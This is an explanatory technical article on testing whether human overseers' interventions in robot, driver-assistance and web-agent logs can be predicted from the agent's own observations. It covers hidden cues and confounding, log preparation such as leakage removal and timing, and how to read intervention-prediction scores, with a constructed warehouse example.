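# Testing whether human interventions are predictable from an agent's own observations

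## Interventions, observations and hidden cues

Learning from human interventions is a method of training robots and software agents. A person, called the *overseer*, watches the agent and steps in when it is about to do something wrong, and a learning algorithm learns from each intervention. An *intervention* occurs when the overseer blocks the agent's action, replaces it or takes over control. Much of the research concerns robots and vehicles, but records of interventions also exist for agents that operate a web browser. *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026), for example, introduced a set of 400 user sessions.

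A model can learn the wrong lesson from an intervention when the overseer reacts to something the agent cannot sense. For example, an overseer might hear a noise and stop a robot that has no microphone. A model trained on that stop can link it only to what the robot's sensors recorded, such as the look of the floor, and may then treat that kind of floor as dangerous. To check for this, a tester has to determine how well the agent's own observations could have predicted the interventions, and what explains the rest.

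### How an intervention log comes about

Peng, Liu and Zhou (2025), in *Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots*, trained a four-legged robot and a wheeled delivery robot with a person supervising. Every 0.2 seconds their system goes through the same steps:

- The robot takes in an observation *s*, for example a camera image with depth.
- The policy, which is the program that turns observations into actions, proposes an action *aₙ*.
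- The person lets the proposal stand (*I* = 0) or takes over and supplies an action *aₕ* (*I* = 1).
- The robot carries out the resulting action, and the system stores the row (*s*, *aₙ*, *aₕ*, *I*, *s′*), where *s′* is the next observation.

Training finished within 15 minutes, which at five rows a second makes a log of up to 4,500 rows.

A log needs to record the robot's proposed action separately from the action it executed. Once the overseer has taken over, the executed action reflects the overseer's choice, so a log of executed actions alone omits what the overseer objected to. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, recommends recording the two separately, along with the takeover's trigger and outcome. Even in a careful log, the proposed action may not be what the overseer was reacting to. *MILE* (2025) points out that a robot can rarely convey an action without taking it,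 so people often intervene based on what they expect the robot to do.

The *agent's observation* means everything the policy received as input up to that moment, including any history it keeps. That history can matter a great deal. Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (*Q-OIL*, 2026) had eight people supervise a simulated robot on three manipulation tasks and collected about 200,000 time steps. They scored the robot's current action against the best available one, and the scores were nearly the same whether or not the person intervened. Progress over the preceding steps distinguished the two cases much better, because people tended to step in after the robot had stalled. If a policy receives only the latest camera frame, its observation doesn't include the stall, even though the robot's cameras recorded it.

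### What a learner takes from the log

A learner can use the log to imitate the overseer, to estimate how bad an action is, or both. Peng and colleagues do both. For imitation, they train the policy to give the overseer's action a higher probability in the states where the overseer took over. For the estimate, they train a second network to output +1 for the overseer's action and −1 for the action it replaced, and a standard reinforcement-learning update then spreads those values to earlier steps. They write the overseer's decision rule as *I*(*s*), a function of the state alone, so it cannot represent a reason outside *s*. The proposed action gets −1 in the observed state whatever the overseer's reason was.

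Other methods differ in how they set the penalty. In a scheme by Saunders and colleagues, summarised in *Cycle-of-Learning for Autonomous Systems from Human Interaction* (2018), the agent receives a negative reward whenever a person blocks it. *Efficient Learning of Safe Driving Policy via Human-AI Copilot Optimization* (2022) scales the penalty by the difference in direction between the agent's action and the human's. People sometimes intervene at the wrong time, and this scaling keeps the penalty small if the agent was already doing what the human wanted. It does not help when the human had a good reason that the agent could not sense, because the two actions then differ.

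In *How to Learn from What a Human Would Avoid?*, Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) train a model to predict human takeovers. The operator takes control of a robot hand by pressing a foot pedal, and the pedal's state labels every row of data. The model estimates the probability of a takeover at the next step, and the policy is penalised for moving towards states where that probability is high. Success rates on five tasks were 17 to 30 percentage points higher than those of the same learner without the predictive model. However, part of the gain may come from other quantities the model predicts, and each result is based on one operator and one training run.

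Yin and colleagues kept the takeover probability out of the reward, reasoning that it predicts operator behaviour and not task cost. An *intervention model* predicts, from the observation and the proposed action, whether the overseer will step in. A *cost model* estimates how harmful an action is in a given state. The operator in their study followed a fixed rule of taking over only if the hand was about to drop the object or leave the workspace, so the two models would give similar results. The results can differ widely when the overseer has no such rule and has senses the robot lacks.

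### Hidden cues in practice

A *hidden cue* is something that influenced the overseer's decision and is not contained in the agent's observation. The Maniformer Real-World Manipulation Team (2026), in *Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality*, measured what such a cue does to a trained policy. A two-armed robot had to pick up a block with the nearer hand, and the block started outside the view of the robot's camera. The team collected human demonstrations in three ways and ran 30 trials with each resulting policy:

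| How the operator worked | Correct arm | Block picked and placed |
|---|---|---|
| Stood in the room, saw the block and reached at once | 50% | 33% |
| Had only the robot's view, but already knew where the block was | 53% | 40% |
| Made the robot lean over and look, then chose an arm | 100% | 60% |

Random guessing would pick the correct arm half the time. The middle row shows that restricting the overseer to the robot's video feed may not remove hidden cues, because the operator still remembered information that the camera did not show.

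Restricting the operator's view does help in some tasks. *Learning Coordinated Visuomotor Box-Pushing from Solo Demonstrations* (Matsumoto, Kinjo and colleagues, 2026) compared demonstrations from an operator who could see the whole arena with demonstrations from an operator limited to the robot's onboard camera. Every policy evaluated did substantially better when trained on the restricted-view demonstrations. Some teams deliberately let operators have information that the policy lacks. In *Mind the Gap* (2026), operators used side views when plugging in a connector and knew the weight of the objects they sorted, while the policy received neither. These three studies concern demonstrations, in which a person drives throughout, but an overseer who steps in only occasionally has the same extra sources of information.

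### A constructed example: the warehouse robot

The following example is constructed. Its numbers come from no real warehouse, and they are simple enough to check by hand.

A robot drives through a warehouse while an overseer watches from the floor. At every moment the robot proposes to drive on. Its camera shows a clear path in 80% of moments and a cluttered path in the other 20%. A forklift alarm sounds in 5% of moments, independently of the path. The robot has no microphone, so the alarm is a hidden cue. If the alarm sounds, the overseer intervenes with probability 0.90. Otherwise the probability is 0.02 on a clear path and 0.30 on a cluttered one.

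A model that has only the robot's observations can learn the average over alarm and no alarm for each kind of path:

- Clear path: 0.05 × 0.90 + 0.95 × 0.02 = 0.064, or 6.4%.
- Cluttered path: 0.05 × 0.90 + 0.95 × 0.30 = 0.330, or 33%.
- All moments: 0.80 × 0.064 + 0.20 × 0.330 = 0.117, or 11.7%.

More data would not improve these figures, because 6.4% and 33% are the correct rates for someone who cannot hear the alarm. On clear paths, 70% of interventions follow an alarm (0.045 out of 0.064), compared with 14% on cluttered paths. A policy that imitates the log faithfully will stop at about one in sixteen moments when the path is clear, mostly when no forklift is coming.

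### When a hidden cue becomes a hidden confounder

*Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) defines hidden confounders as unobserved variables that influence several observed variables and so create spurious correlations between them. In an intervention log, *hidden confounding* therefore means that a hidden cue affects both the intervention and the outcome the learner is trying to predict.

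The forklift alarm meets that definition if driving on is more dangerous while a forklift approaches. Suppose a learner estimates how often continuing along a clear path ends in harm, using only the clear-path moments in which the overseer let the robot continue. The overseer stopped the robot in nine out of ten alarms, so the alarm is present in only 0.5% of those moments (0.05 × 0.10 out of 0.936). A robot driving without an overseer would encounter the alarm in 5% of clear-path moments. The log therefore under-represents the dangerous moments by a factor of about nine, and the learner underestimates the risk of continuing along a clear path.

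da Costa Cunha, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning*, give the general form. Write *s* for the observed state, *a* for the action, *R* for the result and *u* for the hidden variable:

- Average result in the log: E[*R* | *s*, *a*] = Σᵤ E[*R* | *s*, *a*, *u*] · P(*u* | *s*, *a*)
- Average result if someone sets the action regardless of *u*: E[*R* | *s*, do(*a*)] = Σᵤ E[*R* | *s*, *a*, *u*] · P(*u* | *s*)

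The two lines differ only in the final weight. In the warehouse, with a clear path and the action "drive on", the weight on the alarm is 0.5% in the upper line and 5% in the lower.

The error can be large enough to reverse a decision. Linial, Tennenholtz and Shalit (2024), in *Benchmarks for Reinforcement Learning with Biased Offline Data and Imperfect Simulators*, construct a problem with one state, two actions and a hidden variable *z*. The person or program that produced the data could see *z*, and chose *a₁* whenever *z* was 0 and *a₀* whenever *z* was 1. The chances of a reward are as follows (the paper prints the condition for the 1/6 as *z* = 1, an evident slip for *z* = 0):

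| Action | *z* = 0 (one third of cases) | *z* = 1 (two thirds of cases) | True average | Average in the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a₁* | 1/4 | 1/2 | 5/12 | 1/4 |
| *a₀* | 1/6 | 1/3 | 5/18 | 1/3 |

Action *a₁* is better in both columns and on average. It looks worse in the data because the data contain *a₁* only from the unfavourable cases. A learner without access to *z* picks *a₀*, and would do so even with unlimited data.

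**A distraction.** In this case, a telephone on the overseer's belt replaces the alarm. It rings in 5% of moments, and when it rings the overseer stops the robot with probability 0.90 to answer it. The robot's log is the same as before, with interventions in 6.4% of moments on a clear path and 33% in clutter. But the ringing doesn't make it more dangerous to keep driving, so the uninterrupted moments still give the right harm rate. A learner that treats each intervention as a sign of harm makes some error, because the telephone raises the rates from 2% and 30%, but clutter still looks worse than a clear path. The distraction adds noise, so the learner needs more data.

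**Partial observability.** Hidden confounding also differs from partial observability, which means only that the agent cannot see everything. Suppose the overseer sits in a soundproof office with only the robot's video feed and no other knowledge of the site. The alarm still sounds and the forklift is still dangerous, but the overseer no longer reacts to the alarm. Interventions fall to 2% and 30%, and the alarm is present in 5% of the uninterrupted moments, the same as in the warehouse overall. The robot will fail to avoid forklifts, but the learner's average estimate of harm on clear paths is correct. Linial and colleagues include both cases in their test data. For partial observability, the program that generated the data also lacked the variable, while for hidden confounding it acted on the full state and the researchers removed the variable afterwards. They also built data in which the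 program chose its actions from the last three observations, and they note that concealing this dependence can produce hidden confounding too. This is directly relevant to overseers who respond to a stall.

Some variables are hidden from both the human and the agent. Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska (2025), in *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding*, use the example of airline fares. The airline's experts know about seasons and special events that the data omit. Changes in operating costs also affect fares, but the experts don't know about them when they set the profit margin. Only the seasons and events correspond to hidden cues, because a person has to notice something to act on it. Shao and colleagues also propose an algorithm for learning despite both kinds of hidden variable, but it is a remedy for a problem that someone must already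 have diagnosed.

### The null hypothesis

A test needs a precise statement to reject. Here it is that, given the agent's observation and proposed action, the intervention is independent of everything else about the situation. In symbols:

*I* ⟂ *Z* | (*O*, *A*), or equivalently P(*I* = 1 | *O*, *A*, *Z*) = P(*I* = 1 | *O*, *A*)

*I* is the intervention, *O* the agent's observation and *A* the proposed action. *Z* is any feature of the situation that was present before the overseer acted. It excludes anything later, including the overseer's own steering, because later features depend on the intervention and would trivially break the equality.

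The hypothesis is false in the warehouse. On a clear path, the probability of an intervention is 0.90 with the alarm and 0.02 without it, but under the hypothesis it would be 0.064 in both cases. The hypothesis would be true for the overseer in the soundproof office, even though that overseer stops the robot on only 30% of cluttered paths and nobody can predict which ones. An overseer can be erratic under the hypothesis, as long as the variation is unrelated to the situation.

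It is also false for the telephone, with the same probabilities. Rejecting it therefore shows that a hidden cue exists, but not whether the cue has anything to do with harm. The log has no column for the alarm, so a tester usually cannot compare 0.90 with 0.02 directly and has to look for indirect signs.

### Why one prediction score settles nothing

An obvious indirect sign is how well a model can predict the interventions from the robot's observations. It seems natural to read a high score as a clean log and a low score as a sign of hidden confounding. Both readings can be wrong, because predictability and confounding vary separately. Each cell below describes a version of the warehouse:

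| | Not confounded | Confounded |
|---|---|---|
| **Interventions predictable** | The overseer stops the robot on nearly every cluttered path and almost never on a clear one. The camera shows the clutter. | The overseer treats clutter in the same way, but also responds to a forklift alarm that sounds a few times a month. Most of the rare stops on clear paths follow that alarm. |
| **Interventions hard to predict** | A telephone rings in 5% of moments and the overseer stops the robot to answer it. | The forklift alarm sounds in 5% of moments, as in the constructed example. |

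Observations, proposed actions and interventions follow the same distribution whether the bottom row has the telephone or the alarm. Any score computed from those three columns therefore has the same expected value in both cases, whatever model the tester uses.

The scores in the top row can be almost as close. A rare alarm affects so few moments that the model loses hardly any accuracy by missing it, although those may be the moments when someone gets hurt. A visible proxy can also keep the score high. If forklifts nearly always come through one loading door, a model can predict the stops from seeing the door, and it will keep predicting them there after the warehouse moves its forklifts to another entrance.

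## Preparing the intervention log

A raw intervention log may contain signals that the agent never received, traces of the overseer's own movements, and interventions that had nothing to do with what the agent was doing. These can mislead a tester, and six preparation steps deal with them.

Wang and Zhou (2026) carried out versions of most of these steps in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*. Their dataset, ADAS-TO, contains 16,446 clips of drivers taking back control from driver assistance that controls speed and steering while the driver supervises. The clips come from 364 drivers and 2,585 drives. Each 20-second clip is centred on the moment the assistance switched off and combines road video with the car's motion, the driver's inputs and the status of the assistance. Wang and Zhou were studying braking and safety margins, so a tester looking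 for hidden cues would need to change some of the choices they made.

### Step 1: Fix what counts as the agent's observation

The tester lists every input the policy received, at the resolution the policy received it, and uses nothing else as a predictor. Recordings often contain more information than the policy's input. For example, in the Atari experiments in *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017), the classifier that learned to block actions received colour images of 105 by 80 pixels, while the agent playing Pong received grey images of 42 by 42.

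If the tester adds sound from the warehouse's security cameras to the predictors, and the policy never received that sound, a model can predict the stops that follow a forklift alarm, and the tester wrongly concludes that there is no hidden cue. Leaving out something the policy did receive, such as earlier camera frames, causes the opposite error, because a visible cause then looks hidden.

Outsiders often cannot complete this step for commercial systems. The manufacturer's assistance was driving in about two-thirds of the ADAS-TO clips, while a separate system recorded the video and signals. The recordings do not include which vehicle the assistance had chosen to follow. A model trained on these clips can show what was predictable from the recordings, which may differ from what was predictable from the assistance's own input.

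### Step 2: Date the overseer's decision

Many logs date an intervention by the moment control switched. By then the overseer has already decided to intervene and has often begun to act. Wang and Zhou found that in 65.6% of the takeovers that involved braking or steering, the driver braked or steered before the assistance switched off. The median lead was only 0.08 seconds, less than two frames of the video, but an input window that runs up to the switch will often include the driver's action.

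A tester has to set a threshold to find the first action. Wang and Zhou counted steering only when the car detected the driver's effort and the wheel was turning faster than 2 degrees per second. *When Context Dominates* (2026), a study of drivers responding to takeover requests, used a pedal movement of more than 1% or a wheel rotation of more than 1 degree. Such thresholds miss some interventions, because a driver can also cancel the assistance with a button.

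The driver decides to intervene before making the first movement, so the window should end before that movement. In *BATON*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) studied a separate set of everyday drives and ended each window at least one second before the driver's first override signal. They scored their models by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect model and equals the share of positive cases for a model that guesses. The score was 0.067 with a margin of 0.5 seconds and 0.030 with a margin of 2 seconds. The longer margin also reduced the number of takeovers available for testing from 96 to 76.

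A margin can be too long as well as too short. If a box falls in front of the warehouse robot one second before the overseer stops it, the camera records the box, but a two-second margin cuts it out of the observation. The stop then seems to have been caused by a hidden cue. It is safer to run the test with several margins and report all the results.

The tester also has to count each decision once. If a log has five rows per second, all labeled *I* = 1 during a takeover, a ten-second takeover produces 50 such rows, but only the first reflects a decision to step in. The tester should move that label back to the estimated time of the decision and drop the rows that follow until the agent regains control.

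### Step 3: Remove leakage

*Leakage* here means information in the model's input that exists only because the intervention had already begun. Many authors use the word more broadly. *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal* (2026) credits Kaufman and colleagues with a definition that covers any information about the target that would not legitimately be available at the time of prediction. *REFORMS* (2023), a set of reporting standards for science that uses machine learning, gives the example of a model that predicts sepsis from records that include antibiotics. Doctors typically prescribe these after diagnosing sepsis, so the model's predictions are based partly on a diagnosis that has already been made.

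In an intervention log, the equivalent signals include brake-pedal pressure, steering torque, a pause in a software agent's run and the slowing of a robot after someone presses the stop button. Wang and colleagues measured how much such signals matter by giving the same type of model progressively less information:

| Input to the model | Score | Score from guessing |
|---|---|---|
| All recorded signals | 0.520 | 0.120 |
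| Without four signals from the assistance's own controls | 0.478 | 0.120 |
| Also without six driver-input signals, and with windows ending at least 1 second before the override | 0.056 | 0.035 |

The model in the middle row does about four times as well as guessing, and the model in the bottom row does about 1.6 times as well. Most of the apparent ability to predict takeovers came from data on takeovers already in progress. The last step changed the signals and the timing together, so we can't tell from it how much each contributed.

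Wang and colleagues also checked the signals one at a time. The strongest signal they kept scored 0.247, compared with 0.332 for a status flag they had removed, and they concluded that nothing left in the input was a near-substitute for the label. But the fall in the bottom row shows that the remaining driver inputs still carried a lot of information about overrides. Checking single signals can catch an obvious leak, but an input that passes the check may still be unsafe.

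Sometimes a suspect signal is part of the agent's observation. For example, a driving policy may receive steering torque, so it could have used a driver's light grip on the wheel several seconds before a takeover. Deleting the signal throughout would remove information the agent had. The tester can instead keep the signal up to the end of the window set in step 2, then repeat the test without it to see whether the result changes.

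### Step 4: Separate planned and unrelated interventions

People also step in for reasons that have little to do with the agent's last action, such as to change the warehouse robot's battery. *An Analysis of Driver-Initiated Takeovers during Assisted Driving* (2024) describes earlier work that sorted drivers' reasons into three levels: strategic, manoeuvre and control, which correspond roughly to the route, the current manoeuvre and the moment-to-moment handling of the car. If a tester mixes interventions made for these different reasons, a model may appear to have learned what people consider dangerous when it has learned where they turn off the road.

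Wang and Zhou first used rules based on steering, turn signals and speed to flag likely manoeuvres. Reviewers then watched the full clips alongside the recorded signals. The labels were:

- Continued lane keeping or following: 6,329 clips
- Turning: 4,192
- Stopping for a traffic light, stop sign or similar control: 3,090
- Changing lanes: 2,581
- Atypical, including unusual scenes and clips with too little evidence: 254

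The final analysis used 6,206 manually confirmed takeovers from the first group, or 38% of the original clips. Sorting the clips involved a good deal of judgement. When the team relabelled 325 clips without seeing the earlier labels, the new labels matched the old ones for 79.4% of them. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.53, where 1 is perfect agreement.

A planned intervention can still involve a hidden cue. For example, a driver who takes over to leave the motorway knows the destination, which is hidden from an assistance system without a route. This cue may be as harmless as the telephone on the warehouse overseer's belt. The tester should therefore label planned interventions and analyse them separately instead of deleting them. Asking the overseer for a reason soon after each intervention gives more reliable labels than guessing from video.

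### Step 5: Choose comparison moments

The test also needs moments when the agent was active and the overseer could have intervened but let it continue. If the tester instead compares stops in the warehouse aisles with moments when the robot was parked at its charger, a model can tell the two apart without learning anything about the overseer's decisions.

Timing also matters. *Temporal bias in case-control design* describes a problem in medical studies that compare patients who developed a disease with people who did not. If the study period does not represent the data doctors have when making a diagnosis, the study gives too much weight to features that appear close to the outcome.

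Wang and Zhou compared episodes in which the car was closing on a vehicle ahead. An episode began once the closing speed had stayed at or above 0.5 metres per second for one second. For takeovers, they used the episode still in progress when the assistance switched off. They selected up to two comparison episodes per takeover by these rules:

- The episode came from the same drive.
- It lay in a ten-second stretch with the assistance on and no driver input.
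- The assistance did not switch off within 60 seconds of it.
- The starting speed was within 5 metres per second of the takeover episode's, where possible.

Comparing episodes from the same drive holds the driver and the car constant. Drug-safety researchers similarly compare a patient with the same patient at another time. *Medication safety research by observational study design* notes that this controls for characteristics that stay fixed within a person, but not for those that change over time. Traffic changes during a drive, and speed was only loosely matched. Wang and Zhou relaxed the matching limit for 37.4% of the comparison episodes, and the median starting speed was 22.5 metres per second for these episodes, against 17.2 for the takeovers. They included speed as a predictor to account for the difference.

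Two of the rules use information from after the moment of comparison. Requiring a stretch without driver input and no switch-off for the next minute selects unusually calm driving, so takeovers are easier to distinguish from the comparison episodes than from ordinary driving. Some gap is still useful, because the overseer may already be deciding in the last moments before an intervention. Wang and colleagues left a shorter gap of two seconds on either side of the period in which the model had to predict a takeover.

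**Correcting for sampling.** If the tester uses only some of the comparison moments, the model's probabilities will be wrong. In 10,000 warehouse moments, the overseer stops the robot 1,172 times on average, 512 times on clear paths and 660 times on cluttered ones. If the tester keeps all the stops and draws 1,172 of the other 8,828 moments at random, stops make up 34% of the clear-path rows, although the true rate is 6.4%.

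The residual, which is the recorded intervention minus the predicted probability, would be wrong on every row. To correct it, the tester multiplies the predicted odds by the fraction of comparison moments sampled:

- Sampling fraction: 1,172 / 8,828 = 0.133
- Corrected odds on a clear path: (0.34 / 0.66) × 0.133 = 0.0685
- Corrected probability: 0.0685 / 1.0685 = 0.064, or 6.4%

This works when the moments are drawn at random. It does not correct for a sample that the tester matched on speed or picked because the moments were calm. With a small log, keeping every eligible moment is simpler.

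### Step 6: Split the data by overseer, drive or episode

The tester trains the intervention model on one part of the log and scores it on another. Neighbouring rows are nearly identical, so a random split by frame puts near-copies of the test rows into the training data, and a model could score well by recognising the scene. In BATON, for example, each window lasts 5 seconds and a new one can start every half second, so neighbouring windows can share 90% of their content. The tester must therefore keep each episode entirely in the training data or entirely in the test data. *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* similarly splits its data by session.

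Whether to hold out episodes or overseers depends on what the tester wants to know. Wang and colleagues tried both on the version of their data that kept the driver inputs. For takeovers, the score was 0.479 on new drivers and 0.532 on later drives by drivers already in the training data. For predicting when drivers switched the assistance on, the scores were 0.236 and 0.454, a much wider gap. Part of what the models learned was specific to the driver or the car. The test could not separate the two because nearly every driver used a single vehicle.

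A low score on new overseers could come from a hidden cue or from differences in how cautious people are. Running both splits helps distinguish the two explanations. The warehouse has only one overseer, so the tester would hold out whole shifts.

Every fitted part of the analysis has to be fitted on the training data alone. *REFORMS* warns that even rescaling the training and test data together passes information between them. One predictor in *ADAS-TO* came from a separate model of human braking, which Wang and Zhou refitted for each test driver without that driver's data.

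Correcting errors of this kind can overturn a field's conclusions. Kapoor and Narayanan (2022), in *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, re-examined studies that predicted civil wars. Every paper that claimed complex models outperformed the much older method of logistic regression failed to reproduce because of leakage in the wider sense. When the errors were corrected, the complex models did not perform substantively better.

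### The disengagement model in ADAS-TO

Wang and Zhou used the prepared data to ask whether a driver is more likely to take over when the car approaches another vehicle differently from how a human would. They measured the approach by *looming*, the closing speed divided by the distance. A car closing at 5 metres per second from 50 metres away has a looming of 0.1 per second.

They first fitted a model of human braking to 822 cases in which the driver followed the same vehicle for at least five seconds after taking over. At each moment before a takeover, they started this model from the car's actual state one second earlier and calculated the looming a human driver would have produced. *Excess looming* is the amount by which the real value exceeds it:

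Excess looming = max(0, observed looming − looming under the human model)

Wang and Zhou followed each closing episode for up to three seconds, in quarter-second steps. At each step, a logistic model estimated the chance that the assistance would switch off before the next step. The predictors included closing speed, looming and its rate of change, the car's own speed, the time since closing began and excess looming. They used driver inputs to select episodes but excluded them from the predictors.

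The main sample contained only episodes without driver input in the three seconds before closing began. It had 1,887 episodes from 182 drivers, of which 619 were takeover episodes and 1,268 were comparison episodes. The assistance switched off within the three-second limit in 308 of the takeover episodes. In the rest, the takeover came later, so those episodes counted as driving without a takeover up to the limit.

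For each additional 0.01 per second of excess looming, the odds of a switch-off in the next quarter-second rose by about 20% (95% confidence interval 10.5% to 31.1%). An increase of 0.01 is fairly large, as the median excess was 0.0036 per second. About 1.8% of the quarter-second intervals in the sample ended in a switch-off, and a 20% increase in the odds would raise that to about 2.2%. Neither figure is a rate for ordinary driving, because Wang and Zhou chose which episodes to include.

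Braking changes the car's motion, which is among the predictors, so excluding the pedal signals does not remove this form of leakage. Wang and Zhou therefore repeated the analysis with the driver's first pedal input as the event, and the increase in the odds was again 20%. The result does not seem to depend on motion recorded after the driver touched a pedal.

Adding excess looming only slightly improved prediction for drivers outside the training data. Wang and Zhou measured the chance that the model assigns a higher risk to a random interval with a switch-off than to a random one without, where guessing gives 0.5. Excess looming raised this figure from 0.756 to 0.765, and a more flexible model using only the car's recent motion did about as well. With a threshold that raised false alarms in 5.3% of comparison episodes, the model with excess looming detected 148 of the 308 switch-offs, 90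 of them at least one second ahead. Visible traffic therefore predicts some switch-offs, but this model misses many.

### What filtering costs

Each exclusion makes the data cleaner, but a hidden cue produces exactly the kind of event that looks unclean. Suppose a reviewer in the warehouse watches only the robot's video and discards every stop without a visible reason. The number of stops in 10,000 moments changes as follows:

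| | Before filtering | After filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Stops on clear paths | 512 | 0 |
| Stops on cluttered paths | 660 | 660 |
| Stops during an alarm | 450 | 90 |
| Share of stops during an alarm | 38% | 14% |

The filter has removed 80% of the stops that coincided with an alarm. In the remaining log, the overseer never stops the robot on a clear path, so the overseer's behaviour seems much more predictable from the camera than it is.

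The same thing could happen in ADAS-TO. Wang and Zhou excluded takeovers with unclear road context, which suited their study of braking. They also dropped 218 of the 2,293 takeovers that passed their first screen for closing on a vehicle ahead, because the recorded signals did not track that vehicle well enough. In a separate review of 749 safety-critical takeovers, they found 97 in which a vehicle visible in the video was missing from the recorded signals, appeared late or did not match them. A driver could have reacted to such a vehicle, but a model trained on the signals would have no accurate record of it. The review does not show how many of the 218 dropped cases had this cause, but a filter on tracking quality would tend to remove such cases.

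Correcting labels carries a similar risk. For two of their games, Saunders and colleagues looked for labelling mistakes partly by checking frames where the trained classifier disagreed with the human. This finds lapses of attention, but it would also flag a correct decision that the human based on a cue the agent couldn't observe.

To limit the damage, the reviewer should have access to the full recording, including sound and other cameras, even though the intervention model does not. The tester should also keep each excluded event, note why it was excluded, and run the test with and without these events. If the evidence for a hidden cue appears only when the unclear cases are included, the tester should examine those cases more closely before dismissing them as noise.

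## Predicting interventions and reading the score

Once the log is ready, the tester fits an intervention model and measures how well it predicts the overseer's decisions in the test data. To interpret the score, the tester compares it with the score of a model that ignores the observation, which is easy to calculate, and with the best score any model could reach from that observation. The best possible score is unknown for a real log, so the tester estimates it by trying stronger models and larger training sets until the score stops improving.

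### From the base rate to a sequence model

The simplest model gives every moment the same probability of an intervention, namely the share of training moments in which the overseer stepped in. In the warehouse this *base rate* is 11.7%. One way to score such probabilities is *log loss*. At each test moment, the tester takes the probability that the model gave to what actually happened, and then averages the negative natural logarithms of these probabilities. Lower is better. If something happens that the model thought 90% likely, this adds 0.11 to the sum, but if the model gave it only 1%, it adds 4.6. In the warehouse, always predicting 11.7% gives:

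−(0.117 × ln 0.117 + 0.883 × ln 0.883) = 0.361

The tester then fits models of increasing complexity to the same training episodes:

- A separate base rate for each overseer, which captures how cautious different people are.
- A logistic regression on a few features, such as speed, distance to the nearest obstacle and time since the agent last made progress.
- An ensemble of decision trees, which can pick up combinations of features.
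- A large sequence model, which takes in the full history of observations and the proposed action.

If the sequence model does worse than the logistic regression on held-out episodes, its training has probably gone wrong, and its score is not a reliable measure of how predictable the overseer is.

More complex models sometimes help a great deal. *DeepTake* (Pakdamanian, Sheng and colleagues, 2021) predicted whether drivers in a simulator would respond to a request to take over. Logistic regression was 77% accurate, and a deep neural network 96%. However, the inputs included eye movements, heart rate, skin conductance and a survey on stress and workload, along with data from the car. An ordinary car lacks most of these, so the 96% doesn't measure how well the car's own observations would have predicted the drivers' responses.

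In other cases, a more complex predictor does little better than a simple one. Srinivasan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Continue or Restart?*, tried to predict from the early part of a coding agent's attempt at a software problem whether the attempt would succeed. They started with eight counts taken from the problem description, such as its length, then added as many as 18 counts of what the agent had done. They also tried text embeddings and a fine-tuned language model with 0.6 billion parameters. None of these models was much better than chance at telling successful from failed attempts at the same problem. A shortage of data is unlikely to be the reason, since they had 147,002 attempts, but a much larger model might still do better.

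The choice of inputs matters as much as the type of model. According to *ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026), robot monitors commonly estimate risk from the current observation without predicting what the proposed action would lead to. The paper's monitor adds that prediction. *Reward-DAgger* (Li, Korkmaz and Bıyık, 2026) uses a measure of task progress to decide when the robot needs human help. Progress is a sensible input for an intervention model too, since people often step in after a robot has stalled.

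### Learning curves

A learning curve shows the score on a fixed test set as the training set grows. *Improving Safety in Reinforcement Learning Using Model-Based Architectures and Human Intervention* (Prakash, Khatwani and colleagues, 2019) gives a small example. A person watched an agent move around a simulated island and blocked any step into the water. The researchers then trained a *blocker*, a model that imitates the person's decisions, using data from two kinds of agent. One planned its moves with a learned model of the island, and the other learned by trial and error.

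| Supervised steps | Planning agent: accuracy | Precision | Recall | Trial-and-error agent: accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 78% | 69.4% | 100% | 57% | 53% | 98% |
| 750 | 85% | 80% | 92% | 55% | 52% | 100% |
| 1,000 | 89% | 81% | 100% | 78% | 70% | 96% |
| 2,000 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 86% | 78% | 100% |

Precision is the share of the model's blocks that the person would also have made, and recall is the share of the person's blocks that the model reproduced. With data from the planning agent, the model eventually made no mistakes on the test set. This was possible because the image showed the water, so the person's reason for blocking was always in the observation.

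With data from the trial-and-error agent, accuracy was still rising at 2,000 steps, so 86% was not the limit. Accuracy had dipped slightly at 750 steps, and someone who stopped there might have concluded that more data would not help. A curve therefore needs several points, preferably with several training runs at each. The difference between the two agents also shows that the variety of situations in the data matters as well as the number of steps.

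The blocker's recall of 100% at 750 steps is less impressive because, judging from the three scores, it blocked more than 90% of the test steps, while the person would have blocked about half. A good test score also did not guarantee good protection. With a blocker trained on 1,000 steps, the trial-and-error agent still ended up in the water 157 times during training, compared with 188 without a blocker.

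In the warehouse, the curve flattens early. A model that estimates one probability for clear paths and another for cluttered ones has an expected log loss of about 0.319 after 500 training moments and 0.317 after 5,000. More data can't lower it further. On a real log, a flat curve could also mean that the model is too simple, so the tester should check that more complex models level off at about the same score.

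### Yes-or-no scores when interventions are rare

CowCorpus, a collection of web sessions introduced in *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, shows that some scores can be misleading. Twenty people each used a browser agent to carry out 20 tasks, such as finding a round trip within a budget. Ten tasks were the same for everyone, and the participants chose the rest. At each step, a model received the session so far, the current page and the agent's proposed action. It then had to predict whether the user would intervene or the agent could continue.

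The researchers trained their models on 1,247 steps and tested them on 251, of which 37 were interventions. They reported accuracy (the share of all steps labeled correctly), precision, recall and *F1*. F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), so it is high only when precision and recall are both high.

| Predictor | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "no intervention" | 85.3% | – | 0% | 0 |
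| Always "intervention" | 14.7% | 14.7% | 100% | 0.257 |
| Gemma 27B before fine-tuning | 23.9% | 15.4% | 91.9% | 0.264 |
| Gemma 27B after fine-tuning | 85.3% | 50.0% | 21.6% | 0.302 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, with two examples and reasoning | 64.1% | 22.1% | 56.8% | 0.318 |

The fine-tuned Gemma has the same accuracy as a model that never predicts an intervention, because the 8 interventions it found, out of 37, are offset by 8 false alarms. Fine-tuning did teach it something, since half of its alarms were correct, compared with about 15% for random guessing, but it still missed 29 interventions.

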